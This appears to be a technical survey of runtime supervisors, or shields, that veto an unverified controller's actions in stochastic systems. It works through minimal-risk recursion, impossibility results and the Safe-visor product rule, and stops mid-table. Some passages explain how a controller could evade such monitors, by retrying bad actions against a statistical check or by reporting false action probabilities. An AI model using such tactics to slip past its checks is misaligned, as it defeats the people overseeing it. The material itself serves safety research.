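# Runtime supervisors that veto an unverified controller's actions from the execution history alone

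## The unverified controller, the fallback and the limit on risk

A runtime supervisor sits between a controller and the physical system it drives. At each time step the controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a heater setting. The supervisor either lets the action through or replaces it with the action of a second controller that engineers trust. This lets engineers use a controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, often a neural network. Control engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. In reinforcement learning, where controllers learn by trial and error, it is called shielding, and the supervisor is called a shield.

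In a system without randomness, a given sequence of actions either leads to an accident or does not. When wind, traffic and sensor noise add randomness, often no controller can rule out an accident altogether, so the supervisor limits the probability of one instead. It has to keep the chance of an accident over, say, the next six hours below a limit chosen in advance, for any controller it might face. It has only a model of the system, the history of the current run and the action the controller now proposes. The decision rules that researchers have proposed address whether this information is enough and what drawbacks come with relying on it alone.

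### Why supervise a controller instead of verifying it

Zhong (2023), in *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls a controller unverified when it is difficult to verify or test, and neural networks are difficult to do either with. Verifying a neural network is in general an NP-complete problem, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. When Zhong wrote, verification tools could handle a few layers of a few hundred neurons each, while many networks in use had billions of parameters. For testing, Zhong cites an estimate that driving software would need hundreds of millions of miles on the road to show that it drives no worse than people do. That would take 100 test vehicles, running day and night, more than twelve years, and a developer who ships a new version every month would have to start again each time.

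In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) aim to base the safety argument on the supervisor that checks actions, not on the controller that generates them. Developers can then retrain or replace the controller without redoing the argument, but the argument must hold however the controller behaves.

### From software sandboxes to Safe-visor

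The idea of isolating an untrusted component comes from computer security. A sandbox runs an untested program but lets it reach the critical parts of the host machine only through an interface that enforces rules. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021; first presented at a conference in 2019) applies this idea to control, with the controller as the untrusted program and the physical system as the part to protect. The design is called Safe-visor, from "safety advisor", the paper's term for the fallback controller, and "supervisor". The paper also gives the design's first acceptance rule, a product of probabilities along the observed path.

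Safe-visor's predecessor, the Simplex architecture, also pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one. In the original Simplex, both controllers are built for the same task, and the verified one takes over when the state is at risk of leaving the region from which it can recover. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that this region is usually very conservative, which keeps the high-performance controller out of many situations it could have handled. Later designs enlarged the region and no longer required the verified controller to finish the task. Safe-visor doesn't require this either, but it also handles stochastic systems, whereas Simplex and its descendants handled only deterministic ones, at most with bounded disturbances.

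### One step of the loop

A step begins when sensors measure the current state. The unverified controller proposes an action for that state, and the fallback controller computes its own. The supervisor then estimates the risk of applying the proposed action and using the fallback from the next step on. If that risk is acceptable, the supervisor sends the proposed action to the actuators. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's action. The system then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. The supervisor adds the applied action and the new state to its record, and the next step begins.

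The supervisor assesses an action's risk as if the fallback will take over right afterwards, even though it may well accept the unverified controller's next action too. It can always switch to the fallback if it has to, so the risk under the fallback is the only part of the future it controls.

The fallback does not have to perform the task well. In a car, it might only slow down and keep to its lane, so the passengers would arrive late or not at all. The unverified controller is there to perform the task, so a supervisor that vetoed every action would be as safe as the fallback but of no practical use. A supervisor is *permissive* if it vetoes few actions, and its *acceptance rate* is the share of the unverified controller's actions that it lets through.

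Zhong and colleagues consider controllers whose action in a given state is unknown until the system reaches that state, and whose action in the same state may change with time. The supervisor therefore cannot know what the controller will propose later, or what it would have proposed in states that the run did not reach. Zhong and colleagues remark that if this information were available, someone might be able to verify the controller directly and the supervisor might be unnecessary. The formal model of Wan and colleagues restricts information in the same way, because the record available to the gate contains the actions the system executed but never the rule that produced them.

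The scheme also requires that the unverified controller reach the actuators only through the supervisor, a condition that Wan and colleagues call "no bypass". The supervisor must also be able to evaluate every action the controller can propose.

After a veto in the loop above, the fallback acts and the step ends, but many learned planners propose another action instead. Wan and colleagues show that these retries can make a check unreliable if it is a statistical test. Suppose the test wrongly admits a bad action 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. A controller that submits ten bad actions in turn has a 0.40 probability of getting at least one through, and with fifty the probability rises to 0.92. Retries do not weaken a supervisor that computes risk from an exact model and an exactly measured state, because whether an action passes does not depend on how many were tried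 before it.

### The model and the goal

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models the system. It consists of a set of states, a starting state $x_0$, a set of actions, and for each state $x$ and action $a$ the probability $P(y \mid x, a)$ that the next state is $y$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite in the simplest case. Quantities such as room temperature and vehicle speed vary continuously, so engineers usually divide their ranges into a grid of cells.

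A *path*, or history, is the sequence of states and applied actions up to now, $x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots, x_t$. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every path that could occur. A policy is therefore much larger than a path, which contains only one action per step. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, picture the possible runs as a tree that forks wherever chance or the controller could have gone another way. A single run follows one *branch* of the tree and does not reveal the others.

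Papers differ slightly on what the supervisor observes when a controller chooses at random. The shields of Heck and colleagues receive the probability that the controller picks each action, while the supervisor in Safe-visor receives only the chosen action. This makes no difference for a controller that does not randomise.

The remaining three terms define the safety requirement. The *unsafe set* $U$ contains the states that the system must not reach, such as a collision or a temperature outside the permitted range. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps the safety guarantee covers. The *threshold* $\rho$ is the largest acceptable probability of reaching the unsafe set within the horizon. Its symbol is $\eta$ or $\nu$ in other papers.

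An unverified controller with policy $\pi$ and a supervisor $S$ together also make up a policy. For each path, the combination applies either the action that $\pi$ proposes or the fallback's. Write $S(\pi)$ for this supervised policy. The goal is then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{S(\pi)}\big(x_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \;\le\; \rho \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The probability on the left is taken from the start of the run over all branches of the tree, so $\rho$ limits the risk of the whole run, not of each step separately. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a horizon of 40 steps, on average at most one run in a hundred may enter the unsafe set at any point in the 40 steps.

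The requirement is strict because it must hold "for every policy", including a badly trained network, a network that drifts over time and a controller designed to cause harm. Wan and colleagues go further and allow the controller to observe hidden parts of the state, all the noise so far and the list of actions the gate would admit. No controller can observe future random outcomes.

The horizon is finite because a safety guarantee without a time limit makes sense only if the system can settle in a region it never leaves, as Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) point out in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*. Otherwise the probability of staying safe forever is zero. This is the case, for example, with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and so eventually produces a large enough shock. Heck and colleagues use no fixed horizon and instead bound the probability of ever reaching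 the unsafe set.

### Minimal risk, computed backwards

The *minimal risk* $V_n(x)$ is the probability of reaching the unsafe set within $n$ steps from state $x$ when the system follows the safest policy. The supervised policy is also a policy, so its risk cannot be lower than the minimal risk. If the minimal risk from the starting state exceeds $\rho$, no supervisor can keep the risk at or below $\rho$.

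The way to compute it is to start at the end of the run. With no steps left, nothing more can happen, so the risk is certain or absent:

$$V_0(x) = 1 \text{ if } x \in U, \qquad V_0(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Now take a state $x$ outside the unsafe set with $n$ steps left. An action $a$ leads to the next state $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x, a)$, and from $y$ there are $n-1$ steps to go. The best that any policy can achieve from there is $V_{n-1}(y)$, which the previous round of the computation has already supplied. The risk of taking $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards is therefore the average of these values, and the minimal risk is the average for the best action:

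$$Q_n(x,a) = \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, V_{n-1}(y), \qquad V_n(x) = \min_a Q_n(x,a).$$

Inside the unsafe set $V_n(x)$ remains 1, since a run that has entered it counts as a failure even if it leaves again.

In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues derived this recursion for systems that mix continuous quantities with discrete modes, such as a heater that is on or off. They derived it both by maximising the probability of staying safe at every step and by minimising the probability of entering the unsafe set at some step, and the two results always add up to one. The paper calls a policy "maximally safe" if it attains the optimum. Such a policy need not exist in general, but one always exists when the set of actions is finite, because the recursion then takes the best of finitely many averages.

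The safest action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, even though a policy is allowed to use the whole path. Once the system is in state $y$, the way it got there has no effect on what the model predicts next, so a policy that uses more of the history cannot do better from $y$ onward. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove in general that no policy, even one that uses the full history or randomises, is safer than the best policy that uses only the state and the number of steps left. This result concerns the safest policy and does not settle whether a supervisor can do without the history when it evaluates another controller's action.

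Engineers run the recursion before deployment and store the results in a table, with one entry for each state and number of remaining steps. The same pass yields the fallback controller. In state $x$ with $n$ steps left, the fallback returns the action that attains the minimum in $V_n(x)$, so at runtime it only has to look the action up. The supervisor computes $Q_n(x,a)$ for the proposed action from the stored values by summing once over the possible next states.

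In a room-heating example from Zhong and colleagues, the temperature has to stay between 19 and 21 °C, and the grid has 2,000 cells and 25 heater settings. Over 40 steps, the table has 80,000 entries. Filling them in takes at most about four billion multiplications, a modest amount of computation when there is no deadline. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, so the table soon becomes too large for more complicated systems.

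The table also limits how long the guarantee can last. Each extra step adds another chance of failure, so $V_n(x)$ never falls as $n$ grows. Zhong and colleagues pick the longest horizon for which the minimal risk is at most $\rho$ from every safe state, so that the fallback alone meets the threshold wherever the run begins. For the heated room, with $\rho$ at 1 percent and steps of nine minutes, this gives 40 steps, or six hours. A traffic-light example with $\rho$ at only 0.05 percent allows 8,186 steps of six seconds, more than thirteen and a half hours. Its horizon is longer despite the stricter threshold because the lights can hold traffic density away from its limit far more reliably than the heater can hold the temperature. Heck and colleagues require the minimal risk to be within the threshold only at the starting state, so it may be higher elsewhere.

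The table also gives the *risk increase* of an action, $Q_n(x,a) - V_n(x)$, which is the expected minimal risk after the action minus the minimal risk of the current state. It measures how much risk the action adds compared with the safest choice. It is never negative, because $V_n(x)$ is the minimum over all actions, and it is zero for the fallback's own action.

### A two-step road

A small example illustrates the recursion. A car drives for two steps, and the threshold is $\rho = 0.20$. The unsafe set contains a single state, the crash. At the start, the fallback's action leads with certainty to a dry road. The unverified controller's action crashes the car with probability 0.10, leads to an icy road with probability 0.45 and leads to a dry road with probability 0.45. On the icy road, every action, including the fallback's, crashes the car with probability 0.20. On the dry road, the fallback's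 action never crashes the car, while the unverified controller's action crashes it with probability 0.10. A run ends safely if the car has not crashed after the second step.

The computation begins with the second step, when one step is left. On the dry road, the fallback's risk is 0 and the unverified action's is 0.10, so the minimal risk is $V_1(\text{dry}) = 0$. On the ice, both actions have a risk of 0.20, so $V_1(\text{ice}) = 0.20$.

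At the start, two steps are left. The fallback's action leads to the dry road, where the minimal risk is 0, so its risk is 0 as well. For the unverified action the three outcomes contribute

$$Q_2(\text{start}, \text{unverified}) = 0.10 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.20 + 0.45 \times 0 = 0.19.$$

The minimal risk at the start is the smaller of the two figures, $V_2(\text{start}) = 0$.

| State | Steps left | Risk of the fallback's action | Risk of the unverified action | Minimal risk | Risk increase of the unverified action |
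|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Dry road | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Icy road | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the row for the icy road, the unverified action has a risk increase of zero even though one run in five crashes, because no safer action is available by then. The decision that exposed the car to the ice came a step earlier, and the 0.19 at the start already includes the risk it added.

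The supervisor can accept either of the unverified controller's risky actions alone without exceeding the risk threshold. If it accepts the first and uses the fallback afterwards, the car crashes with probability 0.19. If the fallback drives first and the unverified controller takes over on the dry road, the probability is 0.10. But if the unverified controller drives throughout, the probability is $0.10 + 0.45 \times 0.20 + 0.45 \times 0.10 = 0.235$, which is above the threshold. So if the controller always proposes the risky action, a supervisor that never randomises has to veto it either at the start or on the dry road that follows.

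## Why the current state is not enough, and what the history cannot show

In the example above, whether the supervisor can accept the risky action on the dry road depends on what it accepted at the start, even though the car's state and the number of steps left are the same either way. The past matters here because the risk threshold is above zero. When no risk is acceptable, the supervisor can make every decision from the current state alone.

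### A threshold of zero

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields for systems that must never reach the unsafe set. Such a shield accepts an action only if every state it could lead to has a minimal risk of zero. Otherwise it substitutes an action that meets this condition. Heck and colleagues call it a *classical shield*.

Alshiekh and colleagues find the states with a minimal risk of zero by solving a game between the controller and its environment, in which the environment may choose any outcome that the model allows. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the unsafe set whatever the environment chooses. The game depends only on which outcomes are possible, so engineers can construct a classical shield without estimating probabilities.

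Their running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield vetoes opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still below its limit, and outflow might keep it from overflowing, but outflow is not guaranteed. The state here includes the time since the valve last moved.

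Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have two properties, correctness and minimum interference. Heck and colleagues extend both to thresholds above zero. A supervisor $S$ has *strong safety* if it meets the goal stated earlier, so that the supervised policy $S(\pi)$ stays within the threshold for every policy $\pi$. It has *strong permissiveness* if

$$S(\pi) = \pi \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ with } \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{reach } U) \le \rho.$$

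So a strongly permissive supervisor never changes anything about a controller that would have met the threshold on its own.

At a threshold of zero, a classical shield is both safe and permissive. It is safe because every accepted action leads from a state with zero minimal risk to another such state, and no unsafe state has zero minimal risk. It is permissive because it vetoes an action only if that action leads, with some positive probability, to a state where even the safest policy can fail. A controller that proposes such an action on a path that can occur therefore has a total risk above zero, so permissiveness does not require the shield to accept all of its actions.

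The shield also does not need information about what the controller would do on other branches. The risk of a whole run is the average of the risks on all branches, weighted by their probabilities. Because risks are never negative, this average is zero only if each of them is zero. The zero-risk requirement therefore applies to each branch separately, and the shield needs to check only the current one.

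This strictness blocks actions unnecessarily when some risk is acceptable. One of Heck and colleagues' test systems is a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with a slippery floor and a pit. A controller that pursues reward without regard for safety falls into the pit with probability 0.125. This is below a risk threshold of 0.2, so at that threshold the controller needs no supervision, but the classical shield accepts only 2 percent of its actions.

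### The recovery region in Simplex

In control engineering, the counterpart of the winning region is the recovery region of Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. It contains states from which a simple, verified controller can keep the system safe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questions the common belief that diverse software is robust, and proposes using simple software to keep complex software in check.

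In many of the designs that Zhong and colleagues review, engineers obtain this region from a *Lyapunov function*. This function assigns each state a number, comparable to stored energy, that never rises while the verified controller is running. For a linear system, it can be $x^\top P x$, where $x$ is the vector of measured quantities and $P$ is a fixed matrix. The states with $x^\top P x \le c$ form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and a system that starts inside it stays inside under the verified controller. If the ellipse contains no unsafe state, the supervisor only has to check that each action keeps the system inside. As with the classical shield, the current state is enough to decide, because a system without randomness has no probabilities to add up over a run.

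An ellipse rarely covers every state from which the system could recover. For example, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The exact recovery region contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room, and an ellipse drawn inside it excludes some of them. A supervisor that uses the ellipse is therefore safe but not strongly permissive. The reachability methods that Zhong and colleagues describe exclude fewer recoverable states by calculating which states the system can reach, or which states can lead to the unsafe set.

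### One risky action but not two

Heck and colleagues give a small example of what changes once some risk is acceptable. A system passes through three states in turn. In each of the first two, the controller chooses between a careful action, which always leads to the next state, and a risky one, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. In the third state the controller has no choice, and the system fails with probability 0.1. The threshold for acceptable risk is 0.2.

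| Action in the first state | Action in the second state | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.10 |
| Risky | Careful | 0.19 |
| Careful | Risky | 0.19 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.271 |

One risky action is within the threshold, and two are not. (Heck and colleagues also introduce the example with a threshold of 0.1, but at that limit even one risky action is too many. The threshold of 0.2 comes from their worked calculation.)

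Suppose a supervisor must decide whether to veto the risky action in the second state. From there on, the probability of failure is 0.19 if it accepts and 0.10 if it vetoes, regardless of what the controller did before. The risk taken in the first state still counts after the system has survived it, because the threshold limits the share of all runs that fail, measured from the start. Out of 1,000 runs in which the controller takes the risky action first, 100 fail in the first state and 900 reach the second. If the controller is careful from then on, 90 more fail, for a total of 190. If it takes the risky action again, 90 fail in the second state and 81 of the remaining 810 in the third, for a total of 271.

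A supervisor without memory has to treat the risky action in the second state the same way every time. If it accepts the action there, it must veto the risky action in the first state to stay within the threshold, which interferes with a controller that is risky at first and careful afterwards. If it vetoes the action in the second state, it interferes with a controller that is careful at first and risky afterwards. A supervisor that remembers the first action can avoid both problems, at least for controllers that do not randomise, by accepting the first risky action in whichever state it comes and vetoing a second one.

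### Shields that judge each state afresh

Many shields for probabilistic safety nevertheless have no memory. The best-known come from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, who wanted a shield that still works when every available action carries some risk. Their *δ-shield* compares an action with the safest one available in the same state. In terms of the minimal risk $V$ and the action's risk $Q$ from the earlier recursion, with the step count left out, the shield accepts action $a$ in state $x$ if

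$$\delta \cdot Q(x,a) \le V(x),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, and at $\delta = 0$ every action does. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may carry up to twice the minimal risk. The safest action always passes, so the controller never runs out of options.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that calculates risk over the next ten steps on a program learning to play Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 4 percent of its training games without the shield and 84 percent with it. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the shield raised the share from 4 to 40 percent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the learner's average score from −129 to 340, but the learner won no games with or without it. They explain that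 with three or four ghosts, a ten-step shield cannot stop the ghosts from surrounding the player before it finishes the game.

Even with a longer horizon, the rule would not cap the risk of the whole run. In each of the first two states of the three-state example, the minimal risk is 0.10 and the risk of the risky action is 0.19. If $\delta$ is at or below the ratio of these risks, about 0.53, the shield accepts both risky actions and the system fails with probability 0.271. If $\delta$ is higher, the shield accepts neither, so no value of $\delta$ allows exactly one.

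Jansen and colleagues say that a sequence of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability. They consider a stricter shield, which would calculate an action's risk assuming the controller makes the worst possible choices afterwards, and compare that risk with a fixed limit. Such a shield might leave the controller with no permitted action in some states, or restrict it too much to be useful.

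The ratio also causes mistakes within a single step. In a state with a minimal risk of zero, the shield vetoes every action that adds any risk, for any positive $\delta$. On the two-step road, it would veto the unverified controller's first action, which has a risk of 0.19, even if the threshold were 0.9. In other states it can accept actions that are too risky. Suppose the threshold and the minimal risk at the start are both 0.2, and the controller proposes an action with a risk of 0.3. With $\delta = 0.5$ the shield accepts it, since half of 0.3 is less than 0.2, although no later decision can bring the risk of the run back within the threshold. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\delta$ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which the shield makes each of these mistakes.

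The tests also covered an additive variant, in which $\delta$ limits the risk increase instead of the ratio. One test system manages the power supply of a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. At a threshold of 0.01, the additive shield allowed almost every action of a reward-seeking controller, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state was 0.479, the same as without a shield. In many of the tests, the shield either allowed almost every action or behaved like a classical shield.

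Over a fixed number of steps $H$, the additive variant does limit the total increase in expected minimal risk to $H\delta$, because the controller can add at most $\delta$ at each step. But an engineer has to divide the margin equally among the steps in advance. In the three-state example, the margin between the minimal risk and the threshold is 0.1 and the controller makes two choices, so $\delta$ can be at most 0.05. Each risky action adds 0.09, so the shield vetoes both. A supervisor that does not record how much of the margin the controller has used has to allow for it using the full $\delta$ at every step.

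Shields without memory remain in use. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, treats shields as memoryless because it defines both the environment and the safety requirement without reference to the past. This reasoning is sound for such requirements, but not for a limit on the risk of a whole run, which depends on what has already happened.

### The impossibility theorem

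In the three-state example, the execution history was enough because the system could only fail or move on to a single next state. Heck and colleagues' central negative result concerns systems in which chance can lead to different states, and the controller's behaviour in one state affects how much risk is acceptable in another.

Their example begins with a coin flip. The only initial action leads to one of two states, heads or tails, with equal probability. In each state the controller chooses between a safe action, after which the unsafe set can't be reached, and a fatal action, which leads to the unsafe set with certainty. The threshold is 0.5.

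| Action after heads | Action after tails | Probability of reaching the unsafe set | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose the coin lands heads and the controller proposes the fatal action. If the controller would have chosen the safe action after tails, it is within the threshold and a strongly permissive supervisor must not intervene. If it would have chosen the fatal action after tails too, the supervisor must intervene after at least one of the two results. The history is the same in both cases, since it contains only the start, the coin flip and its result.

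The proof that no supervisor can have both strong safety and strong permissiveness begins with the controller that is fatal at both heads and tails. This controller's risk is 1, so strong safety requires the supervisor to change at least one of the controller's choices. The controller has no choice at the start, so the supervisor must change its choice at heads, at tails, or at both.

Suppose the supervisor vetoes the fatal action after heads. Consider a different controller that proposes the fatal action after heads and a safe one after tails. When the coin lands heads, the supervisor receives the same history and proposal as before, so it vetoes this controller's action too. But this controller's risk is 0.5, which is within the threshold, so the veto violates strong permissiveness.

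Suppose instead that the supervisor accepts the fatal action after heads. Strong safety then requires it to intervene after tails, because otherwise every run of the controller that is fatal on both sides would end in the unsafe set. After tails, the supervisor again cannot distinguish that controller from one that is safe after heads and fatal after tails, so it intervenes on both. The second controller's risk is also 0.5, so strong permissiveness fails here too.

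The argument holds even for a supervisor with exact probabilities and unlimited computing time. The supervisor in the proof lacks only knowledge of what the controller would have done had the coin landed the other way. Randomising does not help, because a supervisor that replaced the fatal action with the safe one only half the time would still alter a controller that strong permissiveness requires it to leave unchanged. The same missing information generally prevents a supervisor from computing the exact risk of the policy that it and the controller follow together, as Zhong and colleagues note.

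To cover other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add another chance event before the coin flip. For a threshold of 0.01, the system could fail immediately with probability 0.005, go on to the coin flip with probability 0.01 and otherwise end safely. If the controller's risk in the coin flip is $p$, its total risk is $0.005 + 0.01p$, which is at most 0.01 exactly when $p$ is at most 0.5, so the same proof applies. The theorem is therefore that, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is at least one system, though not necessarily every system, in which no supervisor is both strongly safe and strongly permissive.

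A supervisor cannot fully guarantee both strong safety and strong permissiveness. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield keeps strong permissiveness by assuming the safest behaviour on the branches it cannot observe, while their pessimistic shield keeps strong safety by assuming the worst. A safe supervisor can also decide in advance which branches may carry the risk, for instance by allowing the fatal action after heads but never after tails. Heck and colleagues call such a supervisor saturated if permitting any further policy would make it unsafe.

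### Controllers that randomise

The conflict arises even with actions much milder than the one in the coin-flip example, as the three-state example shows when the controller itself randomises. The coin-flip example alone may make strong permissiveness seem like something no engineer would want, since the supervisor must allow an action that is certain to end in disaster, merely because the coin could have landed the other way.

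Suppose the controller tosses a fair coin in the first state to choose between the careful and the risky action. The system can then reach the second state by two routes, and the controller may act differently on each. If it takes the risky action in the second state on only one route, its total risk is 0.19 or 0.1855, depending on the route, which is within the threshold of 0.2. If it does so on both, its total risk is 0.2305. The supervisor observes only one route, and the earlier proof still applies. No action in this example has a risk above 0.19 when measured from the state in which the controller takes it.

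With randomising controllers it also matters whether the supervisor receives the probability of each action, as in Heck and colleagues' framework, or only the action drawn, as in Safe-visor. Let $p$ be the probability that the controller takes the risky action in the first state of the example, and $q$ the probability that it does so in the second, by whichever route it arrived. The system survives only if it gets through all three states, so the risk is

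$$1 - (1 - 0.1p)(1 - 0.1q) \times 0.9.$$

A controller that tosses a fair coin in both states has $p = q = 0.5$ and a risk of about 0.188, which is within the threshold. A controller that always takes the risky action has a risk of 0.271.

If the first controller happens to draw the risky action twice, a supervisor that receives only the actions cannot distinguish it from the second controller. To keep the second controller within the threshold, the supervisor has to veto one of the two risky actions, so it also interferes with the first controller, which needed no supervision. A supervisor that also receives the probabilities can calculate the risk from the formula and distinguish the two controllers, but only if the controller's probabilities in the second state do not depend on the route. If they do, the supervisor again lacks information about what the controller would have chosen on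 the route it did not take.

A supervisor that sees only the drawn actions is less permissive, but its safety guarantee is no weaker. A randomising controller could make all its random draws before the run, one for every path that might occur, and then follow the resulting fixed policy. If the supervisor keeps the risk within the threshold for every fixed policy, the randomising controller's risk is an average of risks that are all within the threshold, so it is within the threshold too.

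A supervisor that relies on the controller's reported probabilities must be sure that the controller follows them. A hostile controller could report a 1 percent chance of the risky action and take it every time. Heck and colleagues' framework prevents this because the controller submits the probabilities, the shield passes or changes them, and the action is drawn only afterwards. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning already produce such probabilities, but a black-box controller from another company may output only an action.

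### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

Computer security reached a related limit much earlier. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems do. Schneider uses "security policy" for a requirement on the program, not for a rule that selects actions. Formally, it is a condition on the set $\Sigma$ of all executions that the program could produce. A monitor observes one execution at a time, so it can enforce only conditions of the form

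$$\hat{P}(\sigma) \text{ holds for every } \sigma \in \Sigma,$$

where $\hat{P}$ is a test that applies to each execution $\sigma$ on its own. Schneider calls a requirement of this form a *property*. The monitor also cannot wait for later steps to make up for a violation, and it has to detect every violation after a finite number of steps. These conditions leave only *safety properties*, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

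"The program sends no message after it has read a file" is a safety property, since the record of one execution is enough to determine whether the program has obeyed it. A ban on information leaking from one variable to another is not a property, because whether the value of $y$ reveals the value of $x$ depends on what value $y$ would have had in other executions, which a monitor does not observe.

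A classical shield can enforce "the system never enters the unsafe set" using only the current run, because this is a safety property. A probabilistic limit, such as "the system enters the unsafe set with probability at most 0.01", is not a safety property. A run that ends in a crash could come from a controller that crashes once in a million runs or from one that always crashes. Deciding whether a controller meets the limit requires the whole set of possible runs and their probabilities.

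Schneider's monitors have no information about alternative executions, whereas a supervisor has a model that gives the probability of each outcome that did not occur. Schneider's result therefore does not by itself imply the theorem of Heck and colleagues. The coin-flip example shows that the model is still not enough when the controller's choices after those outcomes are unknown.

Monitors also cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) narrowed Schneider's definition of the enforceable class, which had admitted some requirements that no monitor can enforce. Supervisors of physical systems face the same difficulty, since a car keeps moving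 after its controller stops. Schneider considers replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one essentially equivalent to stopping the program, but in a physical system the supervisor must intervene while an acceptable step is still available. The shield for the water tank therefore has to act at 93 litres rather than 100.

Schneider also explains that when a monitor cannot enforce a requirement exactly, it can enforce a stricter safety property that implies it. Mechanisms that claim to prevent information leaks work this way, and they also block some executions that leak nothing. In the three-state example, "no run contains more than one risky action" is such a property. A supervisor can check it from the history alone, and enforcing it keeps the risk at or below 0.19 for every controller. However, the supervisor also intervenes against the controller that tosses a fair coin in both states,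 even though that controller's risk was already acceptable.

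## The product rule of 2019 and what it guarantees

Allowing at most one risky action per run works in the three-state example because the two risky actions are equally dangerous. In most systems, some actions are riskier than others, so a supervisor with memory has to track how much risk the run has already taken instead of counting actions. Zhong and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, as the acceptance rule of Safe-visor. Their supervisor reduces the history to one number, a product of survival probabilities.

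### The two factors

Let $s(x,a)$ be the probability that the system stays out of the unsafe set on the next step after action $a$ in state $x$:

$$s(x,a) = 1 - \sum_{y \in U} P(y \mid x,a).$$

At step $t$ the supervisor has the product of these probabilities for all the steps so far:

$$S_t = s(x_0,a_0)\; s(x_1,a_1) \cdots s(x_{t-1},a_{t-1}), \qquad S_0 = 1.$$

This product uses the actions the system actually received, whether from the unverified controller or the fallback. A risky action by the fallback therefore lowers $S$ too, and $S$ never rises.

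The other factor concerns the future. It is the probability of surviving the rest of the run if the system receives the proposed action $a$ now and the fallback acts from the next step on:

$$R_t(a) = 1 - Q_{H-t}(x_t,a).$$

The supervisor accepts the proposed action if

$$S_t \times R_t(a) \;\ge\; 1-\rho,$$

and otherwise applies the fallback's action.

In the three-state example the threshold is 0.2, so the product must be at least 0.8. If the controller proposes the risky action in the first state, $S$ is 1 and $R$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because the system must survive both this action and the unavoidable risk in the third state. The product is 0.81, so the supervisor accepts the action, and $S$ falls to 0.9. If the controller proposes the risky action again in the second state, $R$ is still 0.81, but the product is now $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, so the supervisor vetoes it. If the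 controller instead chooses the careful action in the first state, $S$ is still 1 in the second state and the supervisor accepts the risky action, so the rule allows one risky action in either the first or the second state.

The product is exact in this example because the system can survive each step in only one way. $S$ is therefore the probability that a run gets this far, and $S \times R$ is the probability that the whole run is safe if the fallback takes over after the proposed action.

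The rule also takes little computation to apply. To update $S$, the supervisor multiplies the old value by the survival probability of the latest step, which it can look up in the transition table. This takes the same time however long the run has lasted, and the supervisor does not have to store the path. Computing $R$ takes longer, and Zhong and colleagues say the time is proportional to the number of states in the model.

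### The theorem and the horizon condition

Zhong and colleagues state as a theorem that, in any finite MDP, a supervisor using this rule at every step keeps the probability of reaching the unsafe set within the horizon at or below $\rho$. If the theorem were true, the rule would have strong safety.

The theorem does not state any condition on the horizon. The paper gives one separately, as part of the implementation. This *horizon condition* is the choice of horizon described in the first section:

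$$V_H(x) \le \rho \quad \text{for every safe state } x.$$

When a step can have several safe outcomes, $S$ is the probability that a run would get this far if every other branch were as risky as the observed one. The supervisor cannot compute the actual probability, so the theorem holds only if the product $S$ is a safe substitute for it.

### The rule applied to the two-step road

The two-step road from the first section is enough to test this. The threshold there is also 0.20, so the supervisor accepts an action when the product is at least 0.80. The controller always proposes its risky action.

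| Situation | S | R | S × R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Accept |
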